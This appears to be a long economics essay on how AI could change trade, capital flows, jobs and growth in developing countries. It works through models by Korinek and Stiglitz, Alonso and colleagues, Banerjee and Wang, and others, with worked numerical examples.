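In competitive markets, the resource exporter receives a share 1 − γ of world output. If output is 100 and the share is 20 per cent, the exporter earns 20. Suppose AI then lets firms use less material, which raises world output to 110 but cuts the exporter's share to 17 per cent. The exporter's income falls by 6.5 per cent, to 18.7, even though world output has risen by 10 per cent.

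Countries that mainly sell cheap labour face the same risk. Korinek and Stiglitz predict an innovation's effect on wages by asking whether firms would want more or fewer workers at the old wage. The sewing robots described earlier cut the labour needed to make a shirt from 48 minutes to 14, so shirt makers would need fewer workers unless they sold about 3.4 times as many shirts.

Wages can recover later if savers provide enough capital. Suppose AI cuts the cost of making a $100 product to $90 at the old wage and interest rate. Firms want to expand, so they compete for workers and machines. If savers fund the extra machines at the old interest rate, wages have to rise until the product costs $100 again. If machines stay scarce, their owners can take the whole gain and wages can fall. But this recovery helps only workers whose employers get the better technology. A factory in Dhaka that keeps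 its old machines receives less for its shirts.

How much a country loses depends on its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports:

change in real income ≈ x × change in export prices − m × change in import prices

Here x and m are the shares of GDP that the country exports and imports. Bangladesh's clothing exports are worth at most about 12 per cent of its GDP, so a 10 per cent fall in the world price of clothing would cost it up to 1.2 per cent of its income. If Bangladesh also spent 2 per cent of GDP on foreign software and business services, and AI made these 30 per cent cheaper, it would gain back 0.6 per cent.

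Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to reduce the overall need for labour and natural resources, even though data centres use a lot of energy. That would hurt many developing countries, but they think China might gain because its economy has already moved beyond cheap labour. So far, though, the AI buildout has helped push up the price of copper.

### Robots that draw capital to rich countries

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Their model has two countries, one rich and one poor, which make goods with labour, robots and traditional capital such as buildings. "Robots" stands for the whole range of new automation, according to the World Economic Forum's summary of the model, *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* (2020). The model represents the AI revolution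 as a rise in the productivity of robots.

A rich country is more productive than a poor one, so its wages are higher and its firms have more reason to use robots. Suppose robots produce 10 per cent of its output but only 2 per cent of the poor country's. If robots everywhere become 50 per cent more productive, then even before firms buy more of them, output rises by about 5 per cent in the rich country and 1 per cent in the poor one, which widens the gap between them.

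Better robots also raise the return on the buildings and equipment that firms use alongside them, especially in the rich country. If investors can move money across borders, they invest more there and less in the poor country. Suppose this leaves the poor country with 6 per cent less capital than it would otherwise have had. If capital earns a third of income, the country's output falls by about 2 per cent, which outweighs the 1 per cent gain from robots. In the model this fall is temporary, because returns in the rich country decline as it builds up capital, and investment in the poor country then recovers.

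Consumption may fall by less than output, because savers in a poor country can earn higher returns by investing abroad. China, which lends heavily to the rest of the world, would benefit in this way. A country that borrows abroad, such as Kenya, would pay more interest, and its workers would have less equipment.

The damage to poor countries can be permanent in an extended version of the model where robots replace only unskilled workers. Poor countries specialise in products that need many such workers, so the prices of their exports fall.

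| Model | Assumption | Result if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Stiglitz | AI makes poor countries' exports cheaper relative to their imports | Poor countries can gain from trade |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Machines stay scarce, so interest rates stay high | Wages rise in the long run wherever technology improves |
| Alonso and colleagues | Robots easily replace workers | High wages give rich countries less reason to use robots, so the gap widens less |
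| Alonso and colleagues | Investors can move capital between countries | Poor countries' output doesn't dip, but the gap still widens |
| Alonso and colleagues, extended version | Robots replace only unskilled workers | Poor countries' export prices need not fall |

The assumption about unskilled workers doesn't fit generative AI, which is better at office work than at sewing. For a country that exports clothes and buys foreign software, generative AI may lower import prices more than export prices. For the Philippines, it may lower export prices more, because office work is one of the country's main exports.

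There is some evidence that capital is moving towards rich countries. The United States is borrowing heavily from abroad while it builds data centres, although it also did so before the AI boom. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that data centres received more than a fifth of the world's investment in new foreign projects in 2025, and that advanced economies were the leading recipients. But some developing countries are attracting AI investment too, with Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia among the top ten recipients.

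### How much growth forecasters expect

Forecasters usually estimate the gain from AI by multiplying three numbers:

gain in productivity = share of output AI can affect × share of that work where firms use AI × saving on the work

Suppose AI could affect 30 per cent of a rich country's output, firms use it for 40 per cent of that work, and it saves a quarter of the cost. Productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 3 per cent. In a poorer country with more farming and less office work, AI might be able to affect 24 per cent of output, and firms might use it for 20 per cent of that work, so productivity would rise by 1.2 per cent. If firms there used AI as much as those in the rich country, the gain would double to 2.4 per cent.

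The World Bank applied a method like this to 52 countries and found gains in advanced economies more than twice as large as in emerging and developing ones. It attributed two thirds of the difference to how much firms use AI. Few other studies cover poorer countries. According to the World Bank, those that do, including an IMF study by Cerutti and colleagues (2025), generally find much smaller productivity gains there than in advanced economies.

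In the World Bank's most optimistic case, AI raises the growth that advanced economies can sustain in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year, and that of emerging and developing economies from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent. Developing countries would still grow faster than rich ones, but they would catch up much more slowly. Their output would take about 56 years to double relative to that of rich countries, compared with about 25 years without AI. These figures are for total output. Incomes per person would catch up more slowly still, because populations grow faster in many developing countries.

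A simulation by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, suggests a smaller difference. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI adds 0.5 per cent a year to American productivity for ten years. By the end, AI has raised GDP by over 2 percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones, or about 0.2 points a year. If emerging economies halved their lag behind the United States in digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, the difference would be less than 1 point. The paper counts South Korea and Singapore as emerging economies, so the gap may be wider for poorer countries.

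In June 2026 the World Bank published scenarios that apply the same productivity gains to rich and poor countries. The gain is 0.6 percentage points a year in the most cautious scenario, 1 point in the middle one and 1.9 points in the third, where productivity growth rises from 0.8 to 2.7 per cent a year and world growth in the 2030s is the fastest since the 1970s. Adding these gains to developing economies' 4.1 per cent growth would give 4.7, 5.1 and 6.0 per cent, but the Bank calls equal gains "especially optimistic" for these economies.

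The scenarios turn extra productivity into extra output and ignore demand. Vietnamese factories might be able to make 10 per cent more furniture, but they would not produce that much if Americans who had lost work to AI were buying less of it. On the other hand, many estimates of AI's effect on productivity may be too low because they date from 2023 to 2025, before AI agents could complete long tasks on their own.

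### The case for small AI

Some development economists are more hopeful because poor countries have so few experts. A village without an agronomist can gain more from an adequate adviser than an Iowa farm that already has a good one. *World Development Report 2026* makes this case for "small AI", tools that work where electricity, internet access and money are scarce. Some run on a phone without an internet connection. Others let people reach a large model in a data centre by text message or an ordinary phone call.

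One such tool, Nuru, diagnoses crop diseases from a photo of a leaf and was more accurate than government farm advisers. Another, Rori, teaches mathematics by text message for about 5 dollars a pupil. In a randomised trial in Ghana, it raised scores by roughly a year's worth of learning. PROMPTS answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Swahili and has enrolled more than 3 million users. In a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women who used it learned more and sought care more often.

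These tools would raise household income at very different speeds. A farmer who saves a diseased crop has more to sell that season, but a ten-year-old who learns from Rori will probably not start work for at least a decade. Better health matters to families even if it does not raise their income.

Who benefits also depends on where the crop is sold. If most cassava farmers in a country use Nuru and harvest more, the price of cassava falls. Their neighbours then spend less on food and have more money for other things. If coffee growers across Africa did the same, much of the gain would go to coffee drinkers in Europe. Korinek and Stiglitz's concern about export prices therefore applies even to technology that helps farmers without replacing them.

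Some AI tools work poorly outside the conditions they were designed for. One that screened for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photos because the clinic's lighting differed from that in the tool's training images. An AI business adviser in Kenya raised profits at firms that were already doing well and lowered them at weaker firms, whose owners more often followed generic advice. Companies also have little reason to build tools for people who can't pay for them, so governments or charities may have to.

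The World Bank's summary of the report says AI could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but the report's growth estimates are much more modest. Even the most optimistic one, if it held for ten years, would leave developing economies' output 8 per cent higher than without AI, which is about two years of normal growth. The estimates assume that firms keep using AI only as much as they do now, so faster adoption would raise them.

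Evidence is mixed on how far developing countries lag behind in using AI. According to web traffic data, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries. The gap was narrower in the World Bank's 2026 survey of firms. About 20 per cent of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34 per cent in the United States. For AI agents and automated workflows, the figures were 10 and 24 per cent. But the survey covered only firms with at least five workers, and almost nine in ten workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in firms with fewer than ten people.

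Poorer countries can also gain by buying AI services. Gambacorta and colleagues note that emerging economies may pay less for imports that AI makes cheaper to produce. If a clinic in rural Indonesia used to pay 20 dollars for a specialist to read an X-ray and now pays a foreign AI service 1 dollar, it has 19 dollars more per X-ray to spend on nurses or medicines. When a country is short of dollars, paying foreign suppliers can offset these gains.

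### What happens to formal jobs

Average income shows little about how many people have steady, registered jobs, which make it easier to buy on credit. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, model an economy like those of Latin America, where about half of workers are informal, meaning they have no registered job or legal protection. In their model, formal firms use workers, machines and imported AI to make goods that can be traded abroad, while informal businesses use only labour and sell services within the country.

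The model's outcome depends mainly on how easily formal firms can replace workers with AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 1.5 and AI becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 15 per cent more AI per worker. Cheaper AI also lowers firms' costs, so they expand and need more workers. In the main version of the model, formal employment grows when σ is below about 1.35 and shrinks above that.

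That result depends on how readily consumers switch from informal to formal products. If they switch easily, for instance from a street stall to a restaurant chain, formal firms expand more and the turning point rises to about 1.88. If people want the two kinds of product together, extra income from the formal sector also creates demand for informal products such as street food and haircuts. Informal businesses need many workers to meet that demand, and their hiring pushes up wages across the economy. Formal firms then employ fewer people at first, even when AI makes their workers more productive.

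Nobody has measured σ for AI in Latin America, so the model can't predict which outcome the region will get. In Montes-Rojas and colleagues' simulations, a 1 per cent fall in the price of AI raises wages by an average of 0.02 per cent over five years when σ is 1.5, and by 0.08 per cent when it is 0.8. AI prices have fallen much further, but the model is an approximation for small changes, so scaling up these results would be unreliable. The gain also depends on AI becoming cheaper, because wages and formal employment fall for a time when firms adopt more AI at an unchanged price.

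The model probably understates the harm to people who lose formal jobs, because it assumes that formal and informal work pay the same. An accountant in Lima who becomes a taxi driver would normally earn less. The model also has a single representative household, so it can't show one family cutting back while another spends more.

### Ten years of consumption

The table below shows what these views could mean for household spending in emerging and developing economies. It starts from the earlier estimate of 27 trillion dollars a year and assumes that consumption grows at the same rate as output, which would be 4.1 per cent a year without AI.

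Korinek and Stiglitz give no forecast, so their row uses an illustrative loss. If developing economies earn 10 per cent of their income from rich-country buyers, as assumed earlier, and those buyers pay 30 per cent less for the same work, developing economies lose 3 per cent of their income. The loss would be larger in Vietnam, which depends more on these buyers. The row for Alonso and colleagues uses the figures from the robot example, a gain of 1 per cent and a loss of 2 per cent. Consumption still grows by more than 40 per cent in both rows, because AI takes away only part of the growth these countries would otherwise have had.

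| View | Growth in consumption over ten years, per cent | Spending in year ten compared with no AI, trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no effect | 49 | 0 |
| Korinek and Stiglitz: export prices fall (illustrative) | 45 | −1.2 |
| Alonso and colleagues: capital moves to rich countries (illustrative) | 48 | −0.4 |
| Montes-Rojas and colleagues: AI gets slightly cheaper | Just over 49 | Slightly higher |
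| Gambacorta and colleagues: poorer countries gain less than rich ones | Over 49 | Higher |
| World Bank: unequal gains, most optimistic case | 61 | +3.2 |
| World Bank: equal gains in rich and poor countries | 58 to 79 | +2.4 to +8.0 |

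## Can developing countries grow by selling to their own households?

Household spending in developing economies can keep rising only if somebody buys what their workers produce. If AI and tariffs reduce sales to rich countries, more of those buyers will have to be at home. Finding them is an old problem for poor countries, because modern factories and shop chains need many customers to make a profit and most people there have little to spend.

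### Factories that pay only together

In the 1940s the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that many industries might modernise profitably together even though none could do so alone. Economists call this the big push, and Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny modelled it mathematically in *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989). In one version of their model, a factory has to pay more than traditional work does, and its workers spend the extra money on other factories' goods.

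Suppose a country has 200 workers, and its households spend half their money on shoes and half on cloth. Someone working at home makes one pair of shoes or one length of cloth a day and sells it for $1. A factory needs 40 people, such as mechanics and managers, no matter how much it makes, and each additional worker produces three pairs or lengths a day. The factory pays each person $1.60 a day and can't charge more than $1 per item, because home producers would undercut it.

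| Dollars a day | No factories | Shoe factory only | Shoe and cloth factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on shoes | 100 | 120 | 180 |
| Shoe factory's wages | 0 | 128 | 160 |
| Shoe factory's profit | 0 | −8 | 20 |
| Income of the whole country | 200 | 240 | 360 |

The shoe factory raises the country's income by $40 but loses $8, because half of that extra income is spent on cloth. If a cloth factory opens too, its workers buy more shoes and each factory makes a $20 profit, but neither owner wants to open first. The result depends on the higher wage, since a shoe factory that could hire people at $1 a day would make a $40 profit on its own.

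Foreign customers can take the place of the cloth factory. If the shoe factory sold about 23 pairs a day abroad, and the country spent the money on imports, the shoe factory would break even without the cloth factory. Exporting therefore meant that countries like South Korea did not have to start every industry at once.

A home market also needs money to start with. According to *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988), that money has to come from farming or exports, and enough people have to share in it. If a good harvest gives 1,000 families an extra 100 dollars each, they may buy shoes and pots that local factories can make, whereas a single landowner who receives the whole 100,000 dollars may buy an imported car.

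### How large a market a country needs

India grew fast for three decades without relying on exports, while Nigeria, a large country that is also rich in oil, had spells of fast growth but no lasting fall in poverty. Goldberg and Reed (2023), in *Demand-Side Constraints in Development*, asked whether the size and spread of purchasing power could explain such differences. They divided data on 94 countries from 1981 to 2015 into 377 five-year periods. They counted a period as a success if the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day (in 2011 dollars at purchasing power parity) fell continuously, as it did in 214 periods. Average income also rose without interruption in about half of the failed periods, so growth did not guarantee falling poverty.

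They measured each country's market in people:

market size = people outside the middle class + 503 million × middle-class share + allowance for foreign markets

Goldberg and Reed estimate that poverty falls steadily once a country's total market, at home and abroad, reaches the equivalent of about 325 million poor customers. Moving 10 per cent of a country's people into the middle class, meaning those living on 11 to 110 dollars a day, adds as much to that total as about 50 million extra poor customers. The amount added for foreign markets depends on the country's trade agreements and on how large and rich its partners are.

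In a country of 100 million people with 30 per cent in the middle class, the 30 million middle-class people count as 151 million towards the size of the home market. Adding the other 70 million gives 221 million, so the country needs another 104 million from trade to reach the required 325 million. Without trade, 56 per cent of its people would have to be middle class. A country of 250 million would need 30 per cent, and one of more than 325 million would need none, so India and China qualify on population alone. Using 2011 data, Goldberg and Reed find that Indonesia could also manage without trade, but Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and the Philippines could not.

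Sharing income more equally can partly make up for a lack of foreign customers. When Goldberg and Reed simulated incomes as equal as Slovakia's in 1992, the home market grew in China, Indonesia, Ghana and the Philippines. It shrank in Côte d'Ivoire, which was too poor. In a country where the average person lives on 8 dollars a day, perfect equality leaves nobody above 11. Goldberg and Reed recommend spreading the ownership of firms, for example by helping households acquire shares, and suggest land reform for very unequal countries. AI could make incomes less equal if its profits go to a few owners.

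These estimates are rough. The threshold ranges from 84 million to 545 million people in most versions, and in one it reaches 1.6 billion, which Goldberg and Reed consider implausible. The main version classifies 61.5 per cent of the periods correctly, compared with 57 per cent for guessing that poverty fell every time. The formula also uses the middle class's share of the population, not its size, so a country of one million people would pass if 70 per cent of them were middle class, though 700,000 customers are very few for a car factory. The finding that large or fairly equal markets help is more believable than any particular threshold.

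Poverty also fell steadily in more than 70 per cent of the sampled African and Asian countries in 2006–10, despite the crisis in rich countries. That is encouraging, although China was buying a great deal from Africa at the time.

### Better jobs in local services

Dani Rodrik, who documented premature deindustrialisation, now doubts that factories can employ most of the people who need better work. In his Social Europe article *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic*, he estimates that 1.5 billion of the developing world's 2 billion workers are in jobs that neither require a university education nor face foreign competition. These workers include subsistence farmers, street vendors, cooks and shop assistants. Mexico's manufactured exports have grown more than tenfold since it joined a free-trade area with the United States and Canada in 1994, yet its productivity has been declining. Rodrik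 expects African countries that copy East Asia to end up, at best, with a few modern factories surrounded by people in poorly paid work.

Rodrik's alternative is to make local services more productive. A growing middle class wants better shops, restaurants and clinics. Businesses that provide them can pay more, which adds more people to the middle class. Rodrik thinks governments have to help, and *A New Growth Model* (Rodrik, 2026) lists examples such as shorter supply chains for street vendors in Bogotá, software for community health workers in India and a ride-hailing scheme in the Indian state of Haryana. Courses below degree level can also prepare people for good jobs in health care, construction and personal services, according to the IMF's *Rethinking Development* (2026).

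In the slides *Economic Growth in the New Global Context* (2026), Rodrik accepts that the ceiling on growth is now lower and does not promise growth like South Korea's. Local services also earn no foreign currency to pay for imports.

Venkatesan (2026), in *The real choice confronting developing countries*, replies that AI can raise the productivity of these 1.5 billion workers where they are. Venkatesan chairs an energy charity and sits on the board of the software company ServiceNow. A vegetable seller with a phone, for example, can use AI to predict what customers will want the next day. Venkatesan says such tools can double a vendor's earnings in 18 months, and that a digital adviser can raise a small farmer's productivity by an average of 30 per cent, but he gives no source for either figure. He also criticises Rodrik for largely ignoring AI, though the Social Europe column includes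 AI tools adapted to poor countries among its policies.

A vendor's income can double because margins are so thin. Someone who sells 50 dollars' worth of vegetables a day, throws away 5 dollars' worth and takes home 5 dollars would earn 10 if nothing spoiled. But if every vendor in the market eliminated spoilage, lower prices would pass much of the gain on to customers. Venkatesan warns that online platforms could also take the gain by charging vendors higher fees.

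Venkatesan compares AI to the looms that let a South Korean textile worker in the 1960s make perhaps 50 times as much cloth as an Indian worker. But a vendor's gains from cutting waste end once nothing is wasted, whereas a mill with better looms could keep selling more cloth abroad. Venkatesan imagines a garment factory that needs 50 workers instead of 500, and expects jobs in supply and distribution to absorb the other 450. Creating those jobs requires the factory to sell far more, which is harder if its customers in rich countries are cutting back.

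Even a large rise in the workers' earnings would add only a little to rich-country exporters' sales. If the 1.5 billion workers earned an average of 2,000 dollars a year at market exchange rates, and AI raised that by 30 per cent, they would have 900 billion dollars more to spend. If 10 cents of each extra dollar reached rich-country firms, as assumed earlier, those firms would receive 90 billion dollars, about 4 per cent of the central estimate of the demand gap.

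### Who gained from India's services

India is the main test of growth through local services. *Growing Like India* (Fan, Peters and Zilibotti, 2023) finds that businesses serving people nearby, such as shops and restaurants, did much to raise living standards there between 1987 and 2011.

Services grow both because people buy more of them as they get richer and because businesses get better at providing them. Official statistics can't easily separate the two, since they rarely capture improvements such as a cleaner restaurant or a better-stocked shop. Ideas for India's *India's service-led economic growth* explains how economists separated them. They used a 2011–12 survey of household spending to estimate how much more families spend on services when their income rises by 1 per cent, then applied the result to about 400 districts. For example, if rising incomes would have increased a district's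 use of services by 50 per cent but it actually rose by 80 per cent, the model attributes the extra rise to better productivity in services.

Productivity growth in consumer services accounted for a third of the gain in India's living standards, according to the working-paper version of Fan, Peters and Zilibotti's study. Better-off people in cities received most of that third, because they live near the improved shops and spend a larger share of their money in them. If services become 20 per cent cheaper, a family that spends 40 per cent of its budget on them can save 8 per cent, while a family that spends 10 per cent saves only 2. This is a weakness in Rodrik's plan, which is meant to help the poorest workers. It might matter less to foreign exporters, since well-off city dwellers are the Indians most likely to buy imports.

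Johri and Lahiri (2026), by contrast, find that most of the acceleration in Indian growth after the economic reforms of the 1990s came from investment in buildings and machines. Productivity grew slowly throughout and fell after 2016. Part of their disagreement with Fan and colleagues may come from measurement, because a method that relies on official output figures can miss improvements in service quality. The two studies also cover different periods, so even if Fan and colleagues are right about the years up to 2011, services may have contributed less to India's growth since then.

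Africans are also moving from farms into shops, transport and personal care instead of factories, according to Miao's Harvard Kennedy School summary of research by Peters and Zilibotti. The blogger Nicholas Decker says the research measured income by the durable goods families owned, and found that service workers in East and West Africa live about as well as factory workers. Yet in *Do Developing Countries Still Need to Industrialize?*, Decker doubts that a country can take off on services sold only within a city. A barber's customers all live nearby, so the barber can't grow by finding new ones elsewhere. A supermarket chain or hospital group can spread its costs over many cities, but it still needs enough people in each who can afford its prices.

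### When firms shrink one another's market

AI could also weaken the home market. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, describe a town where law offices, accountants and design studios all use AI already. Each firm can keep its team of specialists, which means paying salaries whether or not business is good, or let AI do the work and pay an outside supplier for each job. With a team, it can charge more and spends less of each dollar of sales on AI. A firm therefore gains from keeping its team when

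κM > the wages it would save by automating

where M is the firm's sales and κ is the extra share of each dollar of sales that it keeps, before wages, if it has a team.

Suppose a firm pays the AI supplier 10 cents of each dollar it receives if it has a team and 40 cents if it doesn't, so κ, the difference, is 0.3. Automation removes the whole team, which had cost the firm 100,000 dollars a year, and the owners live elsewhere. Each firm receives 300,000 dollars a year from customers outside the town, and another 60,000 from local workers if all the firms keep their teams.

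| Profit of one firm, thousand dollars a year | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its team | 224 | 170 |
| It automates | 216 | 180 |

If the others keep their teams, the firm should too. If they automate, its sales fall to 300,000 dollars and it does better by automating as well. Both outcomes are stable, but every firm makes 224,000 dollars when all keep their teams and only 180,000 when all automate. The town's outcome can depend on what managers expect, because they reorganise at different times and a manager who expects local sales to shrink has a reason to lay people off now.

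In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs in rich countries, firms automate too much whatever their rivals do, so a tax on automation has to be permanent. In Banerjee and Wang's model of a town, a temporary policy can be enough, because once all the firms have teams, they keep them without it. Banerjee and Wang propose that firms that automate pay firms that keep their teams, with the payments netting to zero. Under similar rules in California and China, carmakers that sell few electric cars already buy credits from those that sell more.

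Local owners would not remove the trap, because they would spend the saved wages in the town but the AI fees would still leave it. Falling wages make the trap less likely, because a firm could then rebuild its team more cheaply. Quick re-employment also makes it less likely. In the example, the trap disappears if laid-off workers soon replace more than 56 per cent of their lost earnings.

### From a town to a country

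Banerjee and Wang model a region that has no currency of its own and whose orders from outside are fixed. A country, by contrast, can let its currency fall. If the town's outside customers were all foreigners who paid in dollars, a rise of more than 11 per cent in the local price of a dollar would lift their orders above 333,000 in local money. A single firm could then afford its team again, as long as wages stayed the same. A country's central bank and government can also support spending, although countries with large foreign debts have less room to do so.

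A large country buys most of its own services, so when layoffs reduce spending, its own firms bear more of the loss than they would in a small country. Brazil and Kenya would also buy most of their AI from abroad, as the region in the model does, whereas much of what American firms pay for AI stays in the United States. The model therefore seems to fit developing countries better than it fits the United States.

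It applies directly to only some of their workers, though. Most of Rodrik's 1.5 billion have no staff to replace with software. The effect would reach them through their customers, for example when a laid-off accountant in São Paulo stops buying lunch at the stall outside the office. Banerjee and Wang do not estimate which real towns or countries are in the range where both outcomes are possible.

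### Selling to the neighbours

Small countries could combine their markets through regional trade. Goldberg and Ruta recommend regional partnerships alongside domestic reforms and better education. Many African countries have joined the African Continental Free Trade Area, and fifteen Asian and Pacific countries belong to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership.

Goldberg and Reed's estimates suggest that such agreements are worth less than trade with rich countries. Goldberg and Reed compare two possible partners for Afghanistan, which has about 35 million people. Pakistan has 200 million people and three times Afghanistan's income per person, so opening trade with it would be equivalent to gaining about 120 million customers. Iran has only 80 million people but ten times Afghanistan's income per person, and opening trade with it would be equivalent to gaining about 400 million.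 By the same estimates, a country of 50 million that joined an area with 1.5 billion people and the same average income as its own would gain the equivalent of only about 48 million customers.

That last result seems too low for a factory that could sell to thirty times as many people, and the evidence for it is weak. Within the margin of error, each multiple of a country's own income could be worth anything from 4 million to 82 million customers. Goldberg and Reed found no clear effect of either the size or the wealth of foreign markets on how fast poverty fell, once they allowed for changes that affected all countries at the same time.

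Which countries belong to a trade agreement may matter more than its size. The Asian partnership includes Japan, South Korea and Australia, where consumers can pay much more for a Cambodian shirt than those in Laos can. The African agreement has no sizable high-income member. Adding a large, poor country can also increase competition among exporters. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the average income of people in member countries fell from more than 11,000 dollars to less than 9,000, and African exporters had to compete with Chinese factories for the same buyers.

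Regional trade helps countries that are short of dollars. If Kenya and Uganda both grow and buy more from each other, neither has to borrow to pay for the extra imports.

### What poor countries could still export

Under Development compares several exports that might replace shirts and call centres. The comparison covers whether each one would earn hard currency (money that foreign sellers accept, such as dollars), employ many people, and make them more productive over time.

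| Export | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling data for AI | Tens of thousands of jobs in Nairobi and Manila | Pay per task halved in one Philippine city after 2022 as work moved to cheaper countries |
| Flowers and processed food | Kenya sells flowers worth over $800 million a year and employs more than 100,000 people | Farms need fewer workers as they improve, and processing plants hire few |
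| Tourism | Africa earned $42.6 billion in 2024 | Small islands lose more than half of each dollar to foreign suppliers |
| Hosting data centres | A very large site employs 100 to 200 people | Most of the profit goes to the operator |
| Iron made with clean energy | The Oshivela plant in Namibia | It employs only dozens of people |
| Workers who go abroad | Filipinos send home about $40 billion a year | Host countries can stop admitting them |

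*Under Development* finds that none of them passes all three tests. Labelling work tends to become unnecessary, because each correction improves the model. Electricity is hard to export for long, because a growing country soon needs it at home. Ethiopia sold surplus hydropower to bitcoin miners and earned about $220 million in its best year, but within three years it was winding down the contracts because its own people and firms needed the power.

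Sending workers abroad comes closest. In the median country studied, the same person earns about four times as much in the United States as at home, and for Yemen the figure is more than 16 times. Rich countries are short of nurses and carers, and AI replaces that kind of work slowly. If AI makes some Americans much richer, they may hire more nannies, but Americans who lose office jobs may want care work too. Remittances also tend to pay for consumption and housing, not new firms, and the Philippines has had no industrial take-off after half a century of sending workers abroad.

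The Philippines would need another 2.4 million migrants, each sending home 5,000 dollars a year, to replace the 12 billion dollars a year it would lose if AI removed 30 per cent of its outsourcing industry. Britain recruited more than 220,000 care workers from abroad after it opened its visa route to them in 2022. It closed the route to new applicants overseas in mid-2025, when care providers still had over 100,000 vacancies.
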